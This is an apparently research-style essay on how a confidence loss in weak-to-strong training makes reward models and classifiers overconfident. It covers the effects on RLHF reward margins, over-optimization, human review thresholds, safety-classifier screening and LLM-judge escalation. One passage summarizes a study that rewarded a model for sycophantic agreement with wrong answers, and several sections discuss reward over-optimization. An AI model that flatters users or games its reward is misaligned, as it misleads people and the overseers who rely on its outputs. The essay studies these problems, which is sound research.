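The first row improved so much because the model was initially underconfident, so rewarding confidence moved it in the right direction. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of the ECE of a model that is right 97% of the time, so at least 0.13 of the initial 0.161 came from underconfidence. The Qwen model did not have the same room to become more confident without becoming overconfident. Its ECE of 0.419 after PPO is about what a model with 58.6% accuracy would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer.

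van Niekerk and colleagues took their preferences from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the reward did not follow the model's growing certainty. Methods that recompute certainty during training can run away. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, a 2026 paper on certainty-based rewards, certainty kept rising in runs on two small models while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early gains followed by collapse for every reward of this kind that it tests. Training amplifies the model's initial preferences, which helps only on problems where its confidence already goes with being right.

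Rewarding the most common answer creates the same loop, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

None of these methods has an outside label to counteract the model's growing confidence. A single weak-to-strong student has one, because at α = 0.75 the weak label makes up a quarter of the target throughout training. In a chain, the original weak label's share falls to 1.6% by the third student, which is almost the same as training on confidence alone. Mixing the original labels back in at each step would limit the drift. If each new label were an equal mix of the original weak label and the previous student's report, the report in the example would level off at 0.957 instead of approaching 1.

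## What does an overconfident student do as a reward model?

Developers often use a model trained on preference comparisons as a reward model. It scores the answers of a second model, called the policy, and training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. If the reward model is overconfident about which of two answers people prefer, the differences between its scores are too large. This does no harm when developers only use the scores to pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The distortion is largest where the weak supervisor was least certain.

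### From probabilities to reward margins

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each answer gets a single score, the reward r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The reward margin, r_A − r_B, equals the log-odds that A is preferred to B. With α = 0.75, the confidence loss raises a preference probability of 0.7 to 0.925, which roughly triples the margin, from 0.85 to 2.51.

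The factor is different for other weak labels:

| Weak label | Margin | Target at α = 0.75, h = 1 | New margin | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.888 | 2.07 | 10.3 times |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 5.4 times |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 2.51 | 3.0 times |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.975 | 3.66 | 1.7 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.9975 | 5.99 | 1.3 times |

The loss divides the probability of the less favoured answer by four, which adds between 1.39 and 1.95 to the margin. This increase is small relative to the margin of a clear preference but very large relative to that of a near-tie. With reverse cross-entropy, no finite margin is optimal, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops.

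### When the size of a margin matters

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks the answers to a single prompt. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Tripling every reward leaves the choice unchanged. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tested best-of-n sampling with n = 4 and reward models trained on weak labels. Averaged over three training datasets, students trained with the confidence loss picked the best answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 47.6% for plain students.

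Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The policy that maximizes it is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives it. The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so tripling all rewards has the same effect as dividing β by three.

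With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.85, the optimal policy favours A over B unless the reference policy writes B more than about 4,800 times as often as A. With a margin of 2.51, the limit is about 80 billion times. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the larger margin still pushes the policy much harder towards answers that the reference policy almost never writes. The reward model has also had the least training on those answers.

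*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how this goes wrong. A reference policy gives three answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst answer has the highest reward.

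| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 4% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.033 | 55% | 0.2% | 45% | 0.67 |

Going down one row from β = 0.3 or β = 0.1 has the same effect as tripling the rewards. Tripling them at β = 0.3 improves the policy, because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, but doing so at β = 0.1 makes the policy worse than the reference. Whether stretched rewards do harm therefore depends on how large β was before the stretching.

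The same arithmetic applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO uses β times the log-ratio between policy and reference as the reward, so raising the target from 0.7 to 0.925 triples the required log-ratio margin.

The original form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, doesn't follow the formula. It scores several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretch. The division doesn't cancel a stretch that is uneven across the answers to one prompt. It also removes useful information, because a group of answers with nearly equal rewards ends up with the same spread as a group with clear differences.

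### How far a threefold stretch could push a policy

Over-optimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. At a given KL divergence from the policy's starting point, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

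If that holds generally, a uniform stretch takes the policy further along the same path, not onto a worse one, and a developer could compensate by stopping earlier. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the developer can't tell from the proxy reward when the gold reward has peaked.

A formula from this line of research gives a rough idea of the cost. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is approximately

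gain = d · (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gain peaks. At k times that distance, the gain is k(1 − ln k) times its peak.

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers are roughly normally distributed. The optimal policy's d is then proportional to the scale of the rewards divided by β, so tripling the rewards triples d. A policy at the peak would move to k = 3, where the formula gives −0.30, so it would end up somewhat worse than the reference. A policy that started at a third of the peak distance would go from 70% of the maximum gain to all of it. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because the curve describes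 policies during training and this calculation applies it to fully optimized ones. But the calculation suggests that a factor of three is large enough to matter.

Some evidence also suggests that requiring larger margins makes over-optimization worse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia-1B to summarize posts with SimPO, a preference method that has no reference policy and requires the preferred answer to win by a set margin. Every run over-optimized, and runs with larger margins did so more. But SimPO applies its margin directly to the policy, so this is only an analogy to a stretched reward model.

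### Why retuning β is only a partial remedy

If every margin were three times too large, tripling β would restore the original policy exactly. A developer who tuned β by answer quality would make this correction without noticing the overconfidence. But the confidence loss increases the margins of near-ties by a larger factor than those of clear preferences, and its targets can contradict one another.

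A calibrated supervisor might prefer answer A to B with probability 0.7, and B to C with the same probability. The two reward margins, each about 0.85, add up to 1.69, so the label for A over C is 0.845. With α = 0.75 and each of the student's predictions hardened in favour of the better answer, the targets become 0.925 for A over B, 0.925 for B over C and 0.961 for A over C.

| Comparison | Original margin | Margin implied by target | Best compromise | Reported probability |
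|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 2.51 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 2.51 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| A over C | 1.69 | 3.21 | 4.37 | 0.99 |

Two margins of 2.51 add up to 5.02, but the target for A over C implies 3.21. Each answer has only one reward, so no set of rewards can meet all three targets. If the three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest at the compromise in the fourth column. The student is then less overconfident about the neighbouring pairs than their targets imply, and more overconfident about A over C.

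Here the answers are evenly spaced, so the compromise stretches every margin by the same factor of 2.6, and multiplying β by 2.6 would undo it. Changing β can't undo the stretching when the spacing is uneven. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.9 to A being better than B and 0.55 to B being better than C. The best compromise raises the margins from 2.20 and 0.20 to 3.18 and 1.92, so the clear preference grows by a factor of 1.4 and the near-tie by a factor of 9.6.

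Suppose the reference policy gives all three answers equally often and β was 1. Raising β to 2.13 restores the original ratio of A to C, but the policy now gives B about 2.5 times as often as C, where the original rewards would have made it 1.2 times. The same problem occurs between prompts, because a single β applies both to prompts on which the supervisor was confident and to prompts on which it was close to guessing, and the rewards for the second kind are disproportionately large.

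This loses information that other researchers deliberately collect. Chittepu and Singhal (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, set training margins using labels for which of two preferences is stronger. This improved the policy's answers compared with other margin-based methods. They also found a trade-off between telling good answers from bad ones and generating good answers, so higher accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee a better policy.

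### When larger margins are an improvement

Copying the weak label can also make the reward differences between answers too small. Suppose the student picks the better answer 95% of the time on comparisons where the weak label is 0.7. A reward margin of 2.94 would match that accuracy. A student that copies the label has a margin of 0.85, while one trained with the confidence loss has a much closer margin of 2.51. With β = 1 and two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, the optimal policy would choose the better answer 70% of the time under the first student's rewards and 92.5% of the time under the second's.

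Whether that is desirable depends on what the 0.7 stands for. If it means that 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, then 0.85 is the right margin, however capable the student is. If instead nearly everyone prefers A and the supervisor is unsure because it can't tell, a more capable student has grounds for a larger margin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, separates these two kinds of uncertainty, attributing disagreement to randomness in the comparison and ignorance to the reward model. A soft label combines them in one number, and the confidence loss increases the margin in either case.

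### What weak-to-strong reward models have shown so far

Gains in accuracy could justify larger margins, but they have been hardest to get in reward modelling. On the ChatGPT preference data, plain students typically had a PGR of about 10%, and Burns and colleagues almost never saw one above 20%. An extra round of finetuning on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with early stopping based on true labels brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. If the supervisor is right 65% of the time and the ceiling model 75%, a PGR of 10% means an accuracy of 66%, far below the 83% break-even point for moving from 0.7 to 0.925.

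Le and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of reward models trained with and without the confidence loss. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised another with 8 billion. They trained each student on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and the other two in its category, with three random seeds.

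| | Plain soft labels | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to ceiling, same dataset | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Average gap to ceiling, other datasets | 6.4 points | 6.3 points |
| More accurate of the two, same dataset | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| More accurate of the two, other datasets | 15 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The ceiling model here was trained on the dataset used for testing. On average, the confidence loss made almost no difference to transfer, but it had large effects in both directions in some cases. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, it lowered accuracy on that dataset from 75.7% to 71.9%, below the supervisor's 74.0%, but raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 54.4% to 61.0%.

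PGR is not much use for these comparisons because the ceiling is often very close to the supervisor. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen ceiling was 0.08 points above the supervisor, so a student that beat the supervisor by 1.2 points had a PGR of 1,537%.

A method that doesn't reward confidence did better than both. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. The penalty reduced the average gap to 5.5 points on other datasets and eliminated it on the training dataset.

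They report accuracy but no calibration error. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data still matters for calibration because confidence may not drop with it. At the optimum for α = 0.75, where confidence is at least 75%, a student with 61% accuracy would be overconfident by at least 14 points. Reinforcement learning causes a similar shift in the data by itself, since the policy's answers become less and less like those in the comparisons.

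### How well calibrated are ordinary reward models?

Besides those for the small models on CAI-Harmless discussed earlier, some results for reward models trained on ordinary preference data provide a baseline without the confidence loss.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty estimate to a reward. Two train an ensemble and use the spread of its scores. One ensemble consists of 20 small networks on top of a language model, and the other of eight lightweight adapters of the model itself. A third method switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much its implicit reward changes. The fourth puts a Bayesian linear model on the language model's representations. The researchers used three preference datasets to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as well as versions already finetuned as reward models. They tested the trained models on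 RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

ECE was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods, and none was consistently the best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The smallest models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they were more certain. The researchers also attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence, but they counted an answer as confident when two uncertainty intervals didn't overlap, rather than using the preference probability.

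These conditions are favourable because the training labels were not weak labels, and the researchers chose their settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. A developer who has only weak labels can't select for calibration in this way.

To measure calibration on preference data, they count every comparison twice, once in each order. If a test set always lists the preferred answer first, even a calibrated model looks badly underconfident, because the first answer wins every time, whatever probability the model gives it.

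In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from users' reactions in 186,000 real exchanges with chatbots, without preference pairs. To measure calibration, they converted its margins into probabilities using two parameters fitted on half of a labelled test set. ECE on the other half was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. The fitting corrects the overall scale of the margins, so stretching them uniformly would not have raised either figure. ArmoRM's remaining error therefore suggests that a reward model's margins can be distorted in ways that changing β would not fix.

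Policies trained with WildReward also did better, averaging 62.6 on six benchmarks against 60.4 with ArmoRM. This is weak evidence about the effect of calibration, because the training method used the rewards only to pick the best and worst of eight answers. Stretching the rewards without changing their order would have led to the same picks.

### Does a bad reward make the policy itself overconfident?

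An exaggerated reward could also affect the probabilities the policy assigns to its own answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested a related case by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was +1 for agreement and −1 for contradiction, with up to 0.5 more for confident wording. After 750 training steps, the model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on five school and ethics subjects.

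| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Finetuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The increase of 0.006 over the original model is well within the noise (p = 0.38). The treatment may have been too weak, since the model already corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training, and a KL penalty held it close to its starting point. Sahoo also recalibrated all three models with 200 labelled questions, which cut their ECE by 40% to 64%. The sycophantic model ended at 0.042 and the one finetuned on correct answers at 0.037, a gap too small to support the paper's suggestion that the reward left lasting damage.

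### The step that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to optimize a policy against weak-to-strong reward models that differ only in the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and listed reinforcement learning against it as future work. Le and colleagues did the same, apart from their best-of-4 test, and *RewardUQ* deliberately excludes reinforcement learning. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) comes closer because it trains policies under simulated weak supervision. But as its title indicates, it compares preference optimization with improving the labels, rather than comparing reward models with larger and smaller margins.

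The gold-model design of Gao and colleagues would suit the missing experiment. The gold model would provide true labels for the weak supervisor, which would label comparisons for two students, one trained with the confidence loss and one without. Each student would serve as the reward model for several policies trained with different values of β, and the gold model would score the results. Comparing the students at the same β would measure the total effect of the confidence loss. Comparing each at its best β would remove the effect of a uniform stretch in the margins. Any remaining difference would have to come from better or worse rankings, or from uneven margins that no choice of β can correct.

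## What does overconfidence do to abstention and human review?

Besides using a model's probabilities as rewards, developers can use them to choose which cases a person checks. In abstention, or selective classification, the model answers where it is confident and refers the rest to a person. With a fixed confidence threshold, an overconfident model refers too few cases. If reviewers instead take a set share of the cases, starting with the least confident, exaggerated confidence does no harm as long as the cases are ranked correctly.

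### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a review carries a loss of c, and reviewers are always right. If the model's answer is right with probability p, accepting it carries an expected loss of 1 − p, so review is better whenever 1 − p exceeds c. This is Chow's rule (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for any number of classes, which is to refer a case for review when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the rule refers cases where that probability is at most 0.9.

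Chow's rule requires the true probability. In practice, developers substitute an estimate, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the plug-in rule. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off.

If the weak labels are calibrated and the student can't improve on them, the confidence loss with α = 0.75 makes the student's reported probability of error a quarter of the true one at the optimum. The reported probability of being correct is therefore at least 0.9 whenever the true probability is at least 0.6.

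| True probability of being right | Report | Correct decision | Decision at a threshold of 0.9 | Added cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.89 | Refer | Refer | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.91 | Refer | Answer | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.925 | Refer | Answer | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Refer | Answer | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | Answer | Answer | 0 |

A case with a true probability of 0.7 therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The decisions are the same as if each review carried a loss of 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.975 would restore the correct decisions, but a real student may not reach the optimum, and finding the right threshold for that student requires true labels.

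Overconfidence does no harm outside the range from 0.6 to 0.9, because the student's confidence stays on the same side of the threshold. Underconfidence does less harm per case, because an unnecessary review adds a penalty of at most 0.1, while a missed one can add almost 0.3. Unnecessary reviews can still add up. If the student is right 95% of the time on inputs with a weak label of 0.7, a student that copies the label refers all of them at a penalty of 0.1 each, while the sharper student answers them at an average penalty of 0.05.

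Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they are less capable than the student. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, the average penalty for a referral is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the confidence threshold for referral drops to 0.7. At the optimum for α = 0.75, the student's confidence is never below 0.75, so it refers nothing. When it is no better than a coin flip on a case, the average penalty is 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would be with a referral.

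### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two measures to describe a model that can abstain: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

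The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences. In the twenty-question example, the sharp and matched students are both more confident on the first ten questions, where they make one mistake, than on the last ten, where they make three. Both curves therefore show a risk of 10% at half coverage and 20% at full coverage, although the sharp student's ECE is 0.17 and the matched student's is 0. The flat student is equally confident in every answer, so its expected risk is 20% at any coverage.

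*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two goals: fixing the acceptable risk and maximizing coverage, or fixing the coverage and minimizing risk. A developer who pursues the first by taking the model's probabilities at face value needs calibration. The second needs only discrimination. Suppose a review costs 0.15, so Chow's rule refers cases below 0.85:

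| Policy | Cost with matched student | Cost with sharp student | Cost with flat student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer cases below 0.85 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Refer the least confident half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Under the fixed threshold, the sharp student answers everything and makes four errors. Even the flat student does better, because it refers everything. Under the fixed share, the sharp student does as well as the matched one, while the flat student's referrals are random.

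Rescaling a model's confidences can't fix a poor ranking of its answers. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a model's accuracy-coverage curve with that of a perfect ranking, under which a model with 80% accuracy would make no errors up to 80% coverage. They attribute the gap to label noise, limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples and practical problems such as a shift in the data. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking.

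Extreme confidence can also erase the ranking between cases. In the earlier chain of three students, the final student's reported confidences for weak labels of 0.7 and 0.9 would both round to 1.00 if the system stored two decimals. Reviewing a fixed share of cases also doesn't adjust when difficulty changes. Reviewers who take the least confident 10% see the same number of cases even on a day when the model is wrong twice as often.

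### Safety classifiers

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the thresholds for answering "yes" and "no" differ. Suppose a classifier screens requests to a chatbot, with a penalty of 10 for allowing a harmful request, 1 for blocking a harmless one, and 0.2 for each review. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to allow the request when p is below 0.02, block it when p is above 0.8, and review everything in between.

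If 1,000 requests each have a calibrated weak label of 0.07, 70 of them are harmful. All 1,000 should go to review, at a total cost of 200. If the student's hardened prediction is 0 and α = 0.75, the student outputs 0.0175 and the system allows every request. The 70 harmful requests get through, at a cost of 700. The student's answer of "harmless" is right 93% of the time, so accuracy alone would give little warning.

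Reviewing a fixed share of requests avoids this distortion only if reviewers choose the right ones. Choosing the requests with scores closest to 0.5 would miss them, because the classifier confidently predicts that they are all "harmless". Reviewers would need to start with the highest-scoring requests that the classifier allows. A fixed share would also be too small during an attack, when the number of harmful requests rises, whereas a threshold on calibrated probabilities would send more requests to review.

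### Disputes between student and supervisor

Disagreement between the student and the supervisor is itself a reason to check a case. If the supervisor has confidence s in its answer and the student gives a different one, the student's confidence at the optimum for α = 0.75 is 1 − 0.25s. A system that adopts the more confident answer will therefore choose the student's whenever s is below 0.8, regardless of how often the student is right in such disputes.

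Whether a reviewer sees the dispute depends on the threshold. The student's confidence in a dispute is never above 0.875, so with a threshold of 0.9 the system still refers every dispute. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts the student's answer whenever s is at most 0.8. In a chain, a second student has confidence of at least 0.9375 in every dispute with the original supervisor, so the system refers none of them even with a threshold of 0.9.

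The confidence loss is meant to prevent the opposite problem, an underconfident student that reproduces the supervisor's wrong labels. The earlier example with independent errors shows the harm from each mistake. Among 1,000 cases, the student and supervisor disagree on 380. The student is right in 240 of these and the supervisor in 140. Both give the same wrong answer in another 60 cases.

| Who settles disputes | Errors in disputes | Shared errors | Reviews | Total cost at 0.1 per review |
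|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (timid student) | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Student (confident student) | 140 | 60 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewer who is always right | 0 | 60 | 380 | 98 |
| Reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time | 76 | 60 | 380 | 174 |

Without reviewers, having the student defer leads to 100 more errors than letting its answer stand, so the argument against timidity holds. But using reviewers, even fallible ones, works better than either policy. If reviewers are reliable, checks at this price are worthwhile when the student is right in 10% to 90% of disputes.

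Reviewing the answers on which student and supervisor disagree is much less useful when both make the same mistakes. In the twenty-question example, this review would find none of the student's four errors, because the supervisor makes them too.

### Deciding which weak labels to use

Abstention can also happen during training. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the weak label only on questions that the student probably can't answer. They decide this separately for each question, whereas the confidence loss gives the student's own prediction the same weight on every input.

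They ask the student questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and record which ones it gets right. They then train it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. On a new task, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives accuracy on three datasets turned into yes/no questions.

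| Dataset and supervisor | Supervisor | Plain student | Confidence loss | Selective | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
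| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method had the best accuracy in all six rows, but it also had the true ARC labels. With the Qwen supervisor, a control that trained on those labels without using P(IK) to choose between answers was 0.6 to 1.6 points less accurate than the selective method. Most of the selective method's advantage over the confidence loss on SciQ and BoolQ therefore came from the selection, though the margins are small.

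A fixed threshold of 0.8 works as intended only if P(IK) is calibrated. The student's answer is the better label whenever it is more likely to be right than the weak label. The Qwen supervisor is right about 80% of the time, so 0.8 is a sensible cut-off for it. GPT-2 is right about 65% of the time, so 0.8 would be too strict if P(IK) were calibrated. Lang and colleagues measured only how well P(IK) separates questions the student can answer from those it can't. Trained on ARC, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.64 on Winogrande (commonsense puzzles) and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on GSM8K (mathematics problems). They call the generalization promising, but it failed on the mathematics problems, where it was most important to identify questions the student couldn't answer.

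*Trust Functions* assesses the supervisor instead. It uses the weak model's internal activations at the last token of its answer to train a small network to predict whether the weak label is correct. The network learns from a benchmark with true labels, then scores weak labels on other benchmarks. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. Every selection method in the experiments keeps the same number of examples, so the results depend on how the scores rank the labels, not on their calibration.

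| Average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks | OLMo2-7B, 1B supervisor | Qwen3-14B, 0.6B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 65.1% | 79.4% |
| Random weak labels | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Supervisor's most confident labels | 69.2% | 85.7% |
| The same, with five worked examples in the prompt | 72.0% | 86.5% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 73.7% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 73.8% | 87.0% |

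Selecting labels by the supervisor's ordinary confidence was no better than choosing at random. Adding five examples to the prompt made that confidence much more useful, so part of the trust function's advantage came from comparing it with a weak baseline. On chess puzzles, the results varied by model family. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 44.1% after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on true labels, while a 13-billion-parameter OLMo student solved 41.5% and 54.5%, respectively. The trust scores were also less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

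For chess, the network favoured easier puzzles. This may help training, but it gives the student less practice on the hard cases that reviewers would most want it to flag. The experiments measured the trained students' accuracy but not their confidence, so the effect on later referrals is unknown.

### Escalation by language-model judges

The most direct measurements of confidence-based referral come from language models that judge other models' answers. Developers usually want these judges to agree with human preferences and to pass uncertain comparisons to a stronger model or a person. The judges are not weak-to-strong students, but they have the same problem with fixed thresholds.

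Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They first accepted every judgement with a confidence of at least 0.9. If the confidences had been calibrated, at least 90% of the accepted judgements would have agreed with people on average. The accepted judgements met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

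Their alternative uses 500 human-labeled comparisons to choose the threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the error rate above the threshold exceeds 10%. They combined this with a cascade in which two cheaper models judge first and GPT-4 judges only the cases they decline. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, but it answered only 55.7% of cases, compared with 89.6% for the fixed threshold.

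In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found the same problem in open models. They set a target error rate of 10% on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences about chat responses.

| Judge | Accepted, fixed threshold | Error rate | Accepted, threshold from labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 25.1% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.3% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 9.9% |
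| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.9% | 18.4% | 54.3% | 9.8% |

*SCOPE* also changes the confidence measure, querying the judge on each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. Its threshold rule subtracts 0.1 for each correct judgement it would accept on the labelled data, adds 0.9 for each wrong one, and requires a total of −1 or less. The judge's probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this to work, because the labels determine the threshold, but poor discrimination reduces coverage. A better-calibrated confidence measure can therefore be a worse choice. The 14-billion-parameter judge's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the averaged probability (0.114 against 0.174), but its AUROC was 0.45 against 0.78, which made it useless for choosing cases to check.

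These guarantees differ in strength. With a 10% error target and no mistakes among the accepted labelled cases, *SCOPE* needs at least 10 such cases, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The limit used by Jung and colleagues needs 22 cases and holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. *Trust Functions* describes a threshold, set using labelled data, for selecting training data. It is based on a looser limit that would need 116 cases at 90% confidence. In the paper's example, a threshold of 0.895 kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

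Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, point out that agreement with people doesn't always rise with a judge's confidence. They train a separate network to rank judgements by how likely people are to agree, and report that this meets agreement targets more often. The guarantee by Jung and colleagues doesn't strictly need agreement to rise steadily with confidence, although Jin, Tao and colleagues treat this as one of its assumptions. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can choose a threshold that is too risky only if the limit is wrong at the first such threshold, which happens in at most 10% of calibration sets. An uneven relationship between confidence and agreement mainly reduces coverage, by making the procedure stop early.

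For judges that choose among ten answers, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, narrow the choice to a short list and then apply a confidence threshold. They report that this method met an 81% agreement target in 90% to 97% of runs, compared with 48% to 79% for a single threshold. Some of these figures can't be right. For the smallest judge on one dataset, they report that a single threshold succeeded in 47.6% of runs, with an average agreement of 74% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of runs could reach 81%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the two-step method.

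*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. JEV is a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities without explanation. When its confidence was below 0.9, the researchers passed the pair to GPT-6 Astra. They set this threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others. The system escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which included 85% of JEV's errors. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone.

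The same threshold would work much worse with a judge that is confident when wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6's and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have let about two thirds of Gemini's errors through unchecked.

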